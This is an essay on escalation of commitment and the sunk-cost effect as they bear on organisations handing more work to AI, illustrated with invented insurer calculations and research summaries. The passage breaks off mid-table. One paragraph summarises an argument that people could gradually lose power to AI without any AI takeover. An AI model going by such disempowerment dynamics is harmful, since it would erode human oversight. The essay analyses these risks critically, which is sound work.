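# Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in growing reliance on AI

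## What escalation of commitment is, and why it is asked of AI

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a course of action, or adding resources to it, after news that it is failing. Researchers have studied it since 1976, along with the closely related sunk-cost effect, in which people are more likely to continue something because they have already put money, time or effort into it. Both bear on the use of AI because an organisation that hands work to an AI system must first pay to adapt the work to the system, then decide how much more to let the system do.

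Suppose an insurance office has spent £400,000 over eighteen months adapting its claims handling to an AI system. Clerks relabelled old files, a contractor connected the system to the policy database, and managers rewrote the procedures. The system now reads each claim and proposes a payment, which a claims handler checks before the office pays. The office must decide whether to let the system settle claims under £1,000 without that check. At the meeting, somebody says that after spending £400,000 it would be absurd to keep paying people to check the system's proposals. The remark may be partly sound, since the relabelled files and the database connection make the next step cheaper than it would be for an office starting from nothing, but the office can't recover the £400,000 whatever it decides.

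Letting the system settle small claims would be a handover, a decision to let an AI system do or decide something a person did before. Adaptation spending is the money, time and effort that went into fitting work, data, staff and procedures to the system. Most of it is a sunk cost, because the office has already incurred it and can't recover it now. If the supplier would refund unused licences, that part is not sunk. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) restates the rule from microeconomic theory that people should decide on current and future benefits and costs alone. The sunk-cost effect is a departure from that rule.

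### Money already spent, and bad news

Economists and psychologists approached the subject through money already spent. In a piece for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the economist Richard Thaler recalls that he and a friend had free tickets to a basketball game in Buffalo but stayed at home because of a snowstorm. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price. In 1980 Thaler proposed that, other things being equal, paying for the right to use something makes consumers use it more. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, extended this from using a purchase to continuing any endeavour, and from money to effort and time. They traced the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful and tested it in ten experiments, most of them questionnaires.

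Organisation researchers began by studying persistence after bad news. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, proposed that bad results can make people commit more to a decision instead of reversing it, and tested this on 240 business students in a role-playing exercise. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one mixed and one failed attempt to repeat the result, so it is less secure than its fame suggests. In Brockner's (1992) summary of Staw's fuller 1981 account, people put in money, time or even their sense of who they are, hoping to reach a goal, and then receive negative feedback. Kelly and Milkman, in the encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, describe the choice they then face between moving what is left into something more promising and staying in the hope that persistence succeeds. De-escalation is reducing commitment to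 the earlier course, by abandoning it or changing it substantially. For the claims office, that could mean switching the system off or keeping it only for sorting the post.

The sunk-cost effect and escalation overlap, but they are different. A person can go to a play because they paid for the ticket, which isn't escalation if nothing has suggested the play is bad. A manager can also keep funding a failing project mainly to protect a reputation, rather than because of the money already spent. Roth and colleagues treat the sunk-cost effect as one of several drivers of escalation, and they note that researchers have often confused it with others, such as the wish to complete a project that is nearly done. If an audit finds that the insurer's system underpays one claim in twelve and the office gives it more authority anyway, that looks like escalation, but it does not yet show that the £400,000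 influenced the decision.

Persistence does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) simulated how projects receive further resources, and the simulation produced what looks like escalation without any decision error. Northcraft and Wolf, as reported by Arkes and Blumer, argue that someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, since further waiting raises the chance that the bus will come. An outsider who sees only the length of the wait cannot tell whether the person is being patient or is trapped by the time already spent.

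Because studies measure the sunk-cost effect in very different ways, from slices of pizza eaten at a fixed-price buffet to the stated chance of funding a project, researchers convert their results to a common scale. The usual one is an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

d = (average with high sunk cost − average with low or no sunk cost) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

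In an invented example, managers who have paid for a system rate their willingness to extend it at 60 out of 100 on average, and managers who have paid nothing rate theirs at 50. The standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary between managers, is 20 within each group. The effect size d is therefore 0.5, meaning that past payment raises the average rating by half a standard deviation. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, uses this calculation to compare results from settings as different as buffets and building projects.

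### Progress decisions and utilisation decisions

Roth and colleagues criticize much of the literature for lumping together different kinds of choices. They distinguish these choices by whether the benefit depends on spending more money and whether the thing invested in is finished.

A progress decision is a choice about whether to put more resources into something unfinished. Suppose a family has paid for half a loft conversion when the builder finds that the roof beams need replacing. Half a loft is of little use, so they must either find more money or lose what they have put in. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, is the standard large-scale example. Its costs far exceeded expectations early in development, and its backers continued, arguing that the money already invested should not go to waste. In the claims office, a progress decision might concern a half-built module for reading medical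 reports. Two-thirds of the budget is spent, the module misreads handwriting, and the contractor wants another £150,000 to finish it.

A utilisation decision is a choice about whether, or how much, to use something the chooser has already bought. For example, someone has a theatre ticket when a friend offers her a special Italian dinner on the same evening. She would prefer the dinner but goes to the play because she has paid for it. A diner who takes a third plate at a buffet to get their money's worth is deciding how much to use. With AI, an office might hold a year's licences for a program that drafts letters to customers. Its staff write better letters unaided, and just as fast, but the manager tells them to use the program because the office has already paid for the licences.

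The vote on small claims is mostly a utilisation decision, because the system is finished and letting it settle claims alone is a further use of it. It becomes a progress decision to the extent that the office must buy something new, such as automatic fraud checks to replace the handler's review, before unreviewed settlement can bring any benefit. Many real handovers are probably a mix of the two.

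The classification affects how we should expect a past payment's influence to change over time. Roth and colleagues predicted that in utilisation decisions this influence would weaken as the payment receded into the past, and the studies they pooled support this. For progress decisions, they predicted that it would grow over a series of separate but economically linked choices. If both predictions are right, an office that pays for adaptation once and then only widens the system's use should gradually stop caring what it paid, while an office that pays for new adaptation before every handover should continue to be influenced by its earlier spending.

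### The question, and three claims inside it

The question is whether past spending on adaptation makes the next handover to AI seem more worthwhile than it is. The handover's forward value, V, is its future benefits minus its future costs. A is the value the deciders act on, and S is the sunk adaptation spending. If past spending has this effect, A − V rises with S when V stays the same.

It is hard to keep V the same because adaptation spending usually changes it too, and for good reasons. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. Edison could raise output by 25 per cent while adding only 2 per cent to his costs, since much of the manufacturing cost was already sunk. He made the extra lamps and sold them in Europe for less than their full cost of production but well above the added cost of making them. His associates thought this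 was a very poor idea, but his past spending had made the next step cheap, and he was right to take it. The claims office may be in the same position, in which case a strong case for the next handover is correct.

Comparing two offices with the same future but different pasts would separate the two possibilities. Suppose a second insurer receives an identical system as a gift from its parent company, with the files already relabelled and the database already connected. Both offices face the same savings, errors and running costs from then on. If the offices are otherwise alike but the one that paid is more willing to let the system settle claims alone, the payment explains the difference. Thaler's snowstorm example has the same structure. In Arkes and Blumer's version, a man who won his football ticket in a radio contest decides to stay in because of a blizzard, while the friend who paid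 twelve dollars for the seat beside him wants to go.

The £400,000 payment could affect the office's decision in two ways. The decision-makers might openly count it as a reason, which a colleague who knows the textbook rule can challenge. Or they might come to believe that the system works better than it does. There is some evidence for this second effect. Arkes and Blumer found that students told of money already sunk in a project rated its chance of success at 41 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 34 among students told of none. This second error is harder to catch because the business case would contain an overly high forecast but no line for past spending.

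Three claims sit inside the question, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

One claim is that past spending makes an organization reluctant to give up a system. If the system does badly, the office that paid for it will be slower to return claims to people than the office that got it free. US Senator Denton made a well-known argument of this form in 1981, when he defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, by saying that ending it after investing $1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. A nuclear industry executive of the same period, whom Arkes and Blumer quote, hoped to exploit this reluctance by getting so much steel and concrete into the ground before opponents challenged the licence that nobody would stop the plant. Some reluctance is sensible, though. Exit cost, meaning what it would cost from today to return the work to people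 or move it to another system, is a future cost and should count in the decision. If the insurer has let its experienced handlers go, hiring new ones will be expensive whatever the system originally cost.

A stronger claim is that past spending leads people to give the system more authority. Reluctance to give up the system does not by itself have this effect, since the office could keep it and still have a handler check every payment. Studies of sunk costs mostly concern finishing or using the thing the money was for, so they are better evidence about keeping a system than about granting it new authority. A closer parallel may be the "foot-in-the-door" technique, which Freedman and Fraser described in 1966. People who have agreed to a small request, such as signing a petition for safe driving, are more likely to agree later to a large one, such as putting a big road-safety sign on their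 lawn. Arkes and Blumer distinguish this from the sunk-cost effect. It concerns compliance with a request, and the common explanation is that people observe their own behaviour and conclude that they are the sort of person who supports the cause. An office that thinks of itself as "an AI-first insurer" might approve handover after handover for that reason, even if it had spent very little money on AI.

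The remaining claim is that the push grows with each step. Every handover that needs new adaptation adds to the sunk costs and gives the people deciding more past choices to justify. Roth and colleagues predict this pattern for progress decisions. They draw on Staw and Ross, who argued in 1989 that escalation comes from many small influences, none strong enough alone to keep a person in a losing course. This is a stronger claim than that the push stays constant, which would justify about as much suspicion of the fifth handover as of the first. If the push grows, an office needs its strictest scrutiny late in the sequence, when it has probably become used to saying yes.

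### Many small handovers

Whether escalation of commitment affects reliance on AI matters particularly to writers on AI's long-term risks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental adoption of AI, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. They expect firms that cede control to AI to have an advantage over competitors that keep strict human oversight. They also expect firms to stop investing in human skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the replacement more likely and more necessary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A sunk-cost effect would add pressure from inside each organisation, and could lead it to complete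 a handover to AI even when no competitor was forcing the decision and continuing would leave it worse off.

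## Working out whether the next handover pays from here on

To apply the rule that past costs don't count, an organisation has to list the options still open, estimate the future benefits and costs of each, and choose the one with the greatest net benefit. A handover decision has at least three options: hand over more work, keep the current arrangement, or return work to people. Money already spent doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same under all three. The organisation needs to assess returning the work even if nobody wants to do it, because handing over more can be better than the current arrangement and still worse than going back.

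### An illustration with three options

In this invented example, an American insurer has spent $900,000 fitting its claims handling to an AI system, which proposes payments that human handlers then check. Letting the system settle small claims alone would cost another $300,000, and managers expect it to bring in $450,000, so this handover has a forward value of $150,000. Keeping the current arrangement has a forward value of zero because it is the baseline for the other two options. Returning all the work to the handlers would cost $250,000 in hiring and retraining and bring in $350,000 by reducing wrong payments and ending licence fees, for a forward value of $100,000. On these estimates, the insurer should let the system settle small claims alone.

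An audit then finds that the system makes more errors than anyone had assumed, and the managers cut the expected benefit of the handover to $330,000. The handover's forward value falls to $30,000, which makes returning the work the best option by $70,000. (The audit might also raise the benefit of returning the work, but the example keeps that figure fixed for simplicity.) A business case that compared the handover only with keeping the current arrangement would still show a profit and would probably be approved.

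Now add the bias. Suppose the manager who decides feels that the $900,000 would go to waste if the handlers took the work back, and without noticing it credits 10 per cent of that sum to any option that keeps the system in use. With V, S and A again standing for forward value, sunk spending and the value acted on, and w for the weight the manager gives to sunk spending:

A = V + w × S, if the option keeps the investment in use

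A = V, if it does not

| Option | Future benefit | Future cost | Forward value | Value with a 10% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over more | $330,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Stay as now | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Return the work | $350,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The manager hands over more and gives up $70,000. This happens whenever w, the weight the manager gives to the $900,000 already spent, exceeds 70,000/900,000, or about 7.8 per cent. If the insurer had spent $2 million, any weight above 3.5 per cent would have been enough. The 10 per cent weight is an assumption, because experiments on sunk costs mostly report effect sizes in standard deviations, which don't convert directly into a share of the money spent.

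The credit adds $90,000 to both expanding and staying, so the difference between them is still $30,000. It leads the manager to reject returning, but does not by itself favour expanding over staying. Suppose the audit had been worse and the benefit of the handover had dropped to $280,000, making its forward value −$20,000. A manager who credits 12 per cent of the sunk cost would then score expanding at $88,000, staying at $108,000 and returning at $100,000, and so would wrongly keep the system but give it no more authority.

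Past spending favours expanding over staying only if the manager gives it more weight when scoring expansion. This could happen if leaving an expensive system half used also feels like waste. With weights of 14 per cent for expanding and 10 per cent for staying, the handover that loses $20,000 scores $106,000 and beats both alternatives. Past spending could also inflate the forecast, as it seems to have done for Arkes and Blumer's students. In that case the error is in V, and deleting the w × S term won't remove it.

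The insurer can check for a hidden credit for past spending by applying the comparison of two offices with different pasts to itself. It can ask what it would choose if it had paid $90,000 for exactly the same system, files and staff. If the answer changes, someone is letting past spending affect the decision.

### An early mistake can make later persistence right

Suppose the insurer takes the biased step, bringing its sunk costs to $1.2 million. The handover disappoints, so returning the work would still bring $350,000 compared with carrying on, before exit costs. Meanwhile, several experienced handlers have left and the insurer has rewritten more of its procedures around the system, which raises the exit cost from $250,000 to $400,000. Returning the work would therefore leave the insurer $50,000 worse off than carrying on, so even an unbiased decision-maker would stay.

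This second decision looks sound on its own. The $1.2 million is still irrelevant to the choice, but the $400,000 matters because the insurer hasn't paid it yet and can avoid it by staying. The biased step cost $70,000 at the time and also removed the insurer's way back. Checking whether sunk costs have distorted an organisation's reliance on AI therefore requires looking at the whole sequence of handovers, because an early mistake can be the only reason a later handover is the right choice.

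A careful decision-maker can calculate some of this in advance. Another invented insurer would gain $30,000 by handing over more work, and returning the work doesn't pay today. There is a 40 per cent chance that next year's audit will make returning the work worth $350,000 before exit costs. If the insurer hasn't handed over more by then, it can withdraw for $250,000, a net gain of $100,000. If it has, withdrawing costs $400,000, so it won't withdraw and gains nothing from the option. Handing over more therefore gives up a 40 per cent chance of $100,000, worth $40,000, to gain $30,000.

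This is an option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information. Leaving it out of a business case will make any handover that is hard to undo look better than it is, whether or not sunk costs sway the people deciding. Leaving out other switching costs has the same effect. An insurer that stores its claims history in a format only one supplier can read will pay more to move to a better system, and should count that expected cost against the step that created it.

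### What the money left behind

The insurer's $900,000 may have bought clean records, a working connection to the policy database, and staff who know which claims the system gets wrong. Like Edison's spare factory capacity, these can make the next step cheaper. Suppose the next handover costs this insurer $300,000 but would cost an insurer starting from nothing $700,000. The comparison already includes that $400,000 advantage because it uses $300,000 as the future cost. A manager who adds a further credit for "everything we've built" counts the advantage twice.

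The assets' cost is a poor guide to their value. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, using a survey of about 28,500 American factories, that AI use was correlated with recent digital infrastructure, such as cloud computing and predictive analytics, but not in the same way with older computer systems on the factory's own premises. This correlation doesn't establish that cloud computing made AI cheaper to adopt, but it fits the idea that some earlier technology spending prepares a firm for AI and some does not, regardless of the amount.

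The best-known argument for patience with adaptation spending is the productivity J-curve. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) observe that a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, requires firms to redesign processes and train people. This takes money and labour that could have produced goods. The resulting know-how is an asset that doesn't appear on balance sheets, so productivity looks worse than it is while firms are building it. Later the know-how adds to output but isn't counted as an input, so productivity looks better than it is.

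They measure the error in the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that went into it. For a single type of capital, their formula is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g<sub>I</sub> − g<sub>K</sub>)

Here λ/z is the full value of a dollar of visible investment, including the invisible assets that come with it, and zI/Y is the share of output that goes into visible investment. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock. In an invented case, each dollar of software comes with two dollars of invisible assets, so λ/z is 3. Software takes 2 per cent of output, and investment in it grows 10 percentage points faster than the capital stock. The error is 2 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.004, so measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, the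 last bracket turns negative and measured growth is too high.

The effect appears to be large for computer hardware and software. In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure when the invisible assets are counted. In a revised version of their working paper, they describe the effects of AI at that time as "small but growing".

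This gives the insurer a good reason not to panic over a bad first year, but only a weak reason to think its own project will succeed. The model assumes that firms build invisible assets until the last one is worth what it cost. That is reasonable for a theory of the whole economy, but the insurer can't assume it about its own project, because $900,000 of retraining and redesign may have produced procedures that nobody will ever want.

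### What happened to firms that adopted AI

Evidence from factories suggests that the early losses are partly real, not just an accounting error. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. After allowing for size, management, equipment and other technology, they found that plants with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity. These plants also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, all signs of a costly reorganisation.

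Well-run plants are probably more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the harm. To get around this, McElheran and colleagues looked at plants that adopted AI because their managers saw no shortage of AI expertise on site. The estimated loss at these plants was about 44 per cent. They made up only about 3 per cent of the sample and tended to have digitised less than others, so the figure doesn't show what an average adopter should expect. A comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of around 2 per cent.

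The upward part of the curve appears in the later data. Manufacturers that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had grown faster in employment, sales and labour productivity than other manufacturers. This comparison leaves out the firms that did not last, so it is weak support for continuing a struggling project. The surveys did not record the year each plant adopted AI, so a manager can't use them to work out when to expect the upturn. They also predate the generative AI tools that spread after late 2022, so the timing for a claims office in 2026 could be quite different.

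Older plants did worst. At plants at least 25 years old, more AI use led managers to drop practices such as having ordinary workers review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of those plants' productivity loss. If such a plant gave up its AI system, it would also have to rebuild the practices it had dropped, which is a future cost even if the business case omits it.

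The pattern is similar among large American companies but harder to interpret. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model grade annual reports from 2016 to 2025 on a five-point scale of AI adoption. Among technology firms, the average net profit margin was 14.4 per cent for those with no sign of adoption, 12.4 per cent for those that had put AI into particular products or processes, and 17.4 per cent for those with AI deep in their business. These are mostly different firms at different stages, so the averages don't establish that a firm with a lower margin at the middle stage will see it recover as it adopts more AI. More profitable firms may simply go further with AI. Yu and colleagues say they make no causal claim, and they found no clear link between adoption and revenue per employee.

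In 2025, about 61 per cent of the insurers in the index were at the pilot stage, about 9 per cent were using AI in production, and none had reached deep integration. These figures give reason to doubt claims that the rest of the industry has already come through the dip.

European data are more encouraging. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed firms in the European Union and the United States and estimated that adoption raises labour productivity by 4 per cent. To separate the effect of AI from the advantages of firms that choose it, the study matched each European firm with five similar American ones and used their adoption in place of its own. Without adjustments for each firm's investment, profitability, debt and total assets, the estimate was about 16 per cent, with or without the American match. Gains were larger at medium and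 large firms, and at firms that also invested in software and data or in training.

That last result suggests that adaptation spending can be worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether a firm should spend more. The 4 per cent is an increase in turnover per employee before subtracting what the firm spent to get it, and the survey's definition of AI includes big data analytics. The insurer still has to compare its next $300,000 with the benefits it expects that money to bring.

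Given these studies, early losses are a weaker sign of failure than they would be for a simple purchase, but managers can also use the studies as a respectable excuse for a failing project. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a newsletter essay by aleximas, suggests that AI adoption may be on the descending part of a J-curve, which would explain why gains are slow to appear in the aggregate data. That may be right for an economy, but in a single office an early dip could precede either success or failure, and the two look the same at first. A manager who appeals to the J-curve ought to be able to name the asset the office is building, such as a reviewed set of difficult claims, and show that it is already reducing errors or correction time.

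### Sound reasons to continue after bad news

Most economists would call it a mistake to continue because of past spending, but several have found cases where it is defensible. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people can reasonably respond to sunk costs because of the information those costs carry, concern for reputation, or limits on money and time. For example, if the insurer has spent $900,000 of a fixed $1.2 million budget, it can't afford a better system that costs $500,000. The earlier spending limits the insurer's options without making any of them more valuable.

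The argument that past spending carries useful information depends on the investor having forgotten some of the reasons for it. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely model an investor who no longer remembers all the reasons for starting a project. A large past payment suggests that those reasons were good, so it can be sensible to continue. High past costs can also suggest that the rest of the project will be expensive, which makes the investor less eager to continue. An organisation that still has the original business case can check whether the reasons hold, so the size of the payment adds little information.

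*Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* (Desai and Chulkov, 2009) reviews theories of why firms continue with troubled information systems, and separates those in which continuing is a mistake from those in which it can be rational. The rational reasons include future options. A firm may be able to use the system for another purpose, change the scale on which it uses it, build further projects on top of it, or pay in stages and stop if the news is bad. If the insurer's system handles small claims badly but detects duplicate invoices well, a comparison limited to small claims would leave out the value of being able to switch its use.

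Desai and Chulkov also describe a case for trying risky projects first. Suppose a firm can run only one technology at a time and will keep the best one it finds. If it starts with a safe program that works tolerably, it may never try a risky one that could have worked far better. Starting with the risky project will often produce bad news early, and an outsider may mistake the plan for escalation. This argument weakens as evidence accumulates. Once the insurer has audited thousands of claims and knows how often its system fails, it will learn little more by continuing.

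Desai and Chulkov cite an estimate that up to 40 per cent of information systems projects show some escalation, and they find it hard to believe that so many cases are irrational. This is a weaker part of their argument, because irrational decisions can be common, and managers sometimes continue a project because stopping would damage their own reputations. Desai and Chulkov count this as rational for the manager and harmful to the firm. Their more useful warning is that a firm that cuts every project after bad news will lose some that would have paid off.

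Sticking with a decision can also have value in itself. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes research by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie on people whose preferences are incomplete, meaning they cannot rank their options. Once they have picked one, keeping to it brings consistency and avoids the trouble of going back and forth. An office that moved claims to the AI system in January, back to handlers in March and to the system again in June would cause confusion, even if each move looked slightly better at the time.

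This stability is a future benefit, so the insurer can estimate its value. In the example, it would have to be worth more than $70,000 to justify handing over more instead of returning the work. The argument also applies best when the options are close or hard to compare. The article's examples are less convincing than its argument, because they are mostly people and companies that eventually succeeded. It contrasts Concorde with Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 computer that failed after its launch in 1983 but whose graphical interface went into the Macintosh a year later. Apple did gain from building the Lisa, but it could have used what it had learned without continuing to sell the machine, just as the insurer can keep its clean records after it stops using the system that prompted it to make them.

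### Waiting for the next model

People can defend a weak AI system by saying that the next model will fix the problem, a defence with no real equivalent in older cases such as Concorde. It deserves a serious answer because AI capability has grown very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If that pace held for a year, the horizon would grow about seventeenfold. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

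Growth like this can make waiting rational. Yu and colleagues describe firms as choosing between paying the high fixed costs of building accurate models themselves and waiting until general-purpose systems become accurate enough. They also report a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which it is best to adopt a transformative technology gradually, because people learn more about the risk with each period that passes without a disaster. In that model, adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster and the possible damage is large. Rapid progress, which a manager might cite as a reason to hand over more now, may therefore be a reason to wait, although a firm whose competitors are already gaining from AI has less freedom to do so.

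Whether the wait is worth it can be worked out for the invented insurer. Returning the work today is worth $100,000. Suppose it keeps the system for another year instead, at a cost of $40,000 in avoidable errors. With probability p the next model restores the original forecast and the handover is worth $150,000. Otherwise the insurer returns the work, still for $100,000. Ignoring interest, the value of waiting is:

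150,000p + 100,000(1 − p) − 40,000 = 60,000 + 50,000p

This exceeds $100,000 only if p is above 80 per cent. If the year of errors costs $20,000 instead of $40,000, p only has to be above 40 per cent. So the decision depends heavily on how much harm the present system does in the meantime, and a handler who checks each payment can keep that harm small.

The calculation also assumes that the insurer will act if the new model disappoints. If it instead keeps the system as it is and waits for the model after that, the $100,000 fallback disappears, and p has to exceed about 93 per cent for the handover to pay, even counting only the first year's errors. A firm date for reconsidering is therefore worth much more than an open-ended promise to do so.

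While it waits for a future model, the insurer could return the work to handlers now, keep the records and the database connection, and test each new model on old claims whose correct payments it already knows. Whether this is better depends on the cost of switching to handlers and back, since rehiring them for a single year could be wasteful. But because the option exists, the case for buying a future model doesn't by itself justify keeping the current one.

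The manager can't get p from METR's figures. A model's ability to complete longer tasks half the time is weak evidence of whether it will underpay one claim in fifty instead of one in twelve, and the insurer's errors may come from missing documents or ambiguous policies, which a better model won't fix. The insurer's own history is better evidence. If the last two upgrades each halved the error rate on the same set of old claims, a third improvement is a reasonable bet. If the error rate barely moved while the models' general scores rose, the manager needs a specific reason to expect the next upgrade to be different.

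## Estimating how far past spending sways a decision

In the example of the American insurer, the manager chose wrongly once she gave past spending a weight of about 8 per cent. Researchers have tried for decades to measure how far past spending sways real choices. Their estimates range from a very large effect to none, and a few show an effect in the opposite direction.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

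In the best-known test with real money, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets to the first 60 people who asked for one for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season. They charged buyers, in random order, the full price of $15 or a reduced price of $13 or $8. The seller said the lower prices were a promotion. The random order matters because people who choose to pay more for something usually want it more, and would use it more for that reason alone. The researchers left out six people who had come as couples, since couples decide together, and collected colour-coded ticket stubs at each of the ten plays.

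Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid in full used an average of 4.11 tickets each. The 19 people who got $2 off used 3.32, and the 17 who got $7 off used 3.29. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, differences small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The early differences in attendance are significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. If the money mattered, $7 off should have reduced attendance more than $2 off, but it made almost no further difference. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) add in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that a higher price may lead people to expect better plays, which would be a sensible reason to go.

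The effect is much bigger in hypothetical scenarios. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival started selling a plane that did the same job, flew faster and cost less to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the money to finish. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing yet, and that an employee had suggested spending its last $1 million of research money on such a plane, with the rival's plane already on sale. Only 10 said yes. Using the standard conversion for yes-or-no answers, the gap between 85 and 17 per cent corresponds to an effect size d of about 1.9.

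The two stories also differ in what the $1 million buys. In one it finishes a $10 million plane, and in the other it buys a whole plane, which must be rather cheap. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and gave 60 more students a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again only 10 agreed. But those students were deciding whether to spend ten times as much. A clean comparison would need a company that had received a nine-tenths-finished plane as a gift, and none of the versions includes one.

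Their ski-trip question shows how easily a price can mislead. Students imagined they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, apparently because it had cost more. In another version, the students had won their choice of trip from a radio station and paid nothing, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer took this as weak evidence on whether spending one's own money matters. It also suggests that many students assumed the more expensive trip was better, even though they were told they expected to enjoy the other one more.

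### Why a past payment might matter

Arkes and Blumer propose that people don't want to appear wasteful. If so, stopping is unpleasant because it means admitting that the earlier money bought nothing, and carrying on postpones that admission. They tested this with two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. A guest cancels when both are hot, and the host can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 would eat the $3 one. This is one of their cleaner results because the dinners differ only in price, and fewer than a quarter of the students chose the more expensive one.

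A dislike of waste can also stop people from buying something better. In another question, a printing company has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers it a press for $10,000 that is 50 per cent faster than its present one and costs half as much to run. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press, but only 43 of 81 did when it had gone on a new press. An office that has just fitted its work to one AI system may turn down a cheaper and better one for the same reason, in which case past spending would hold back a worthwhile handover.

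Thaler's theory of mental accounting offers one explanation for why the payment stays in mind. When buyers pay, they open a mental account with the price as a debt, and they close it when they get the benefit. Giving up the purchase unused would close the account at a loss, which hurts, so they use it. They gradually write off the payment, much as a firm writes down the value of a machine, so giving up the purchase later hurts less.

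Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, adds that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Thaler used it to explain why the man who has paid for his ticket goes out in the snowstorm. Suppose that losing x dollars feels like −√x, that the storm is as unpleasant as losing $16, and that the pleasure of the game, +4, exactly makes up for it. For a fan with a free ticket, going is worth 4 − √16 = 0 and staying at home is also worth 0, so he doesn't mind which he does. For a fan who paid $9:

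going = 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1

staying = −√9 = −3

The fan who is already $9 down goes. Because of that earlier loss, the storm makes him only 2 points worse off, compared with 4 points for the other fan.

The same curve makes people who are behind accept worse gambles. Suppose a project has lost $900,000, and spending another $100,000 has a probability p of bringing back $1 million. Financially, the spending is worthwhile if p is above 10 per cent. For a manager who counts from the start of the project, in units of $100,000, stopping feels like −√9 = −3. Continuing feels like −√10 × (1 − p), since success would bring her back to zero, so she continues whenever p is above about 5 per cent. A manager with no past loss, who values gains by the same square root, would take the same gamble only if p were above 25 per cent. Arkes and Blumer point to a finding that long shots at the racetrack are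 most popular in the last race of the day, when most bettors have lost money.

The error depends on whether the manager still counts the $900,000 as a loss. If she has truly written it off, she decides like someone with no past loss and may even be too cautious. Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to certain losses. Because stopping makes the loss certain, this extra weight favours carrying on even when the odds of success are slim.

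Neither mechanism depends on an inflated forecast. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told half their participants the project's exact chance of success, which left little room for wishful thinking. Those participants still favoured the project more when it had a sunk cost. So an office that corrects an over-optimistic forecast for its AI system may still be swayed somewhat by what it has already spent.

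### The average of 100 results

Roth and colleagues pooled 100 effect sizes from experiments between 1976 and 2013 that varied how much money people had already spent. The average d was 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. This means that a randomly chosen person with the higher sunk cost would be keener to continue than a randomly chosen person with the lower one about 64 per cent of the time. Utilisation decisions, about using something already bought, averaged 0.58 across 38 samples. Progress decisions, about putting more into something unfinished, averaged 0.44 across 62 samples, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

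The underlying effects in progress decisions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, nearly twice the average, even after Roth and colleagues allowed for features such as delay and the kind of participant. In some settings, the effect is probably absent or reversed. They also calculated that it would take 148 more results of zero effect to lower the overall average to 0.2. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether journals have favoured positive results, and unpublished results in the opposite direction would lower the average faster.

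Their clearest finding concerns time. They graded the gap between the earlier payment and the later decision as short, medium or long, and the average effect in each group was as follows:

| Gap since the payment | Utilisation decisions | Progress decisions |
|---|---|---|
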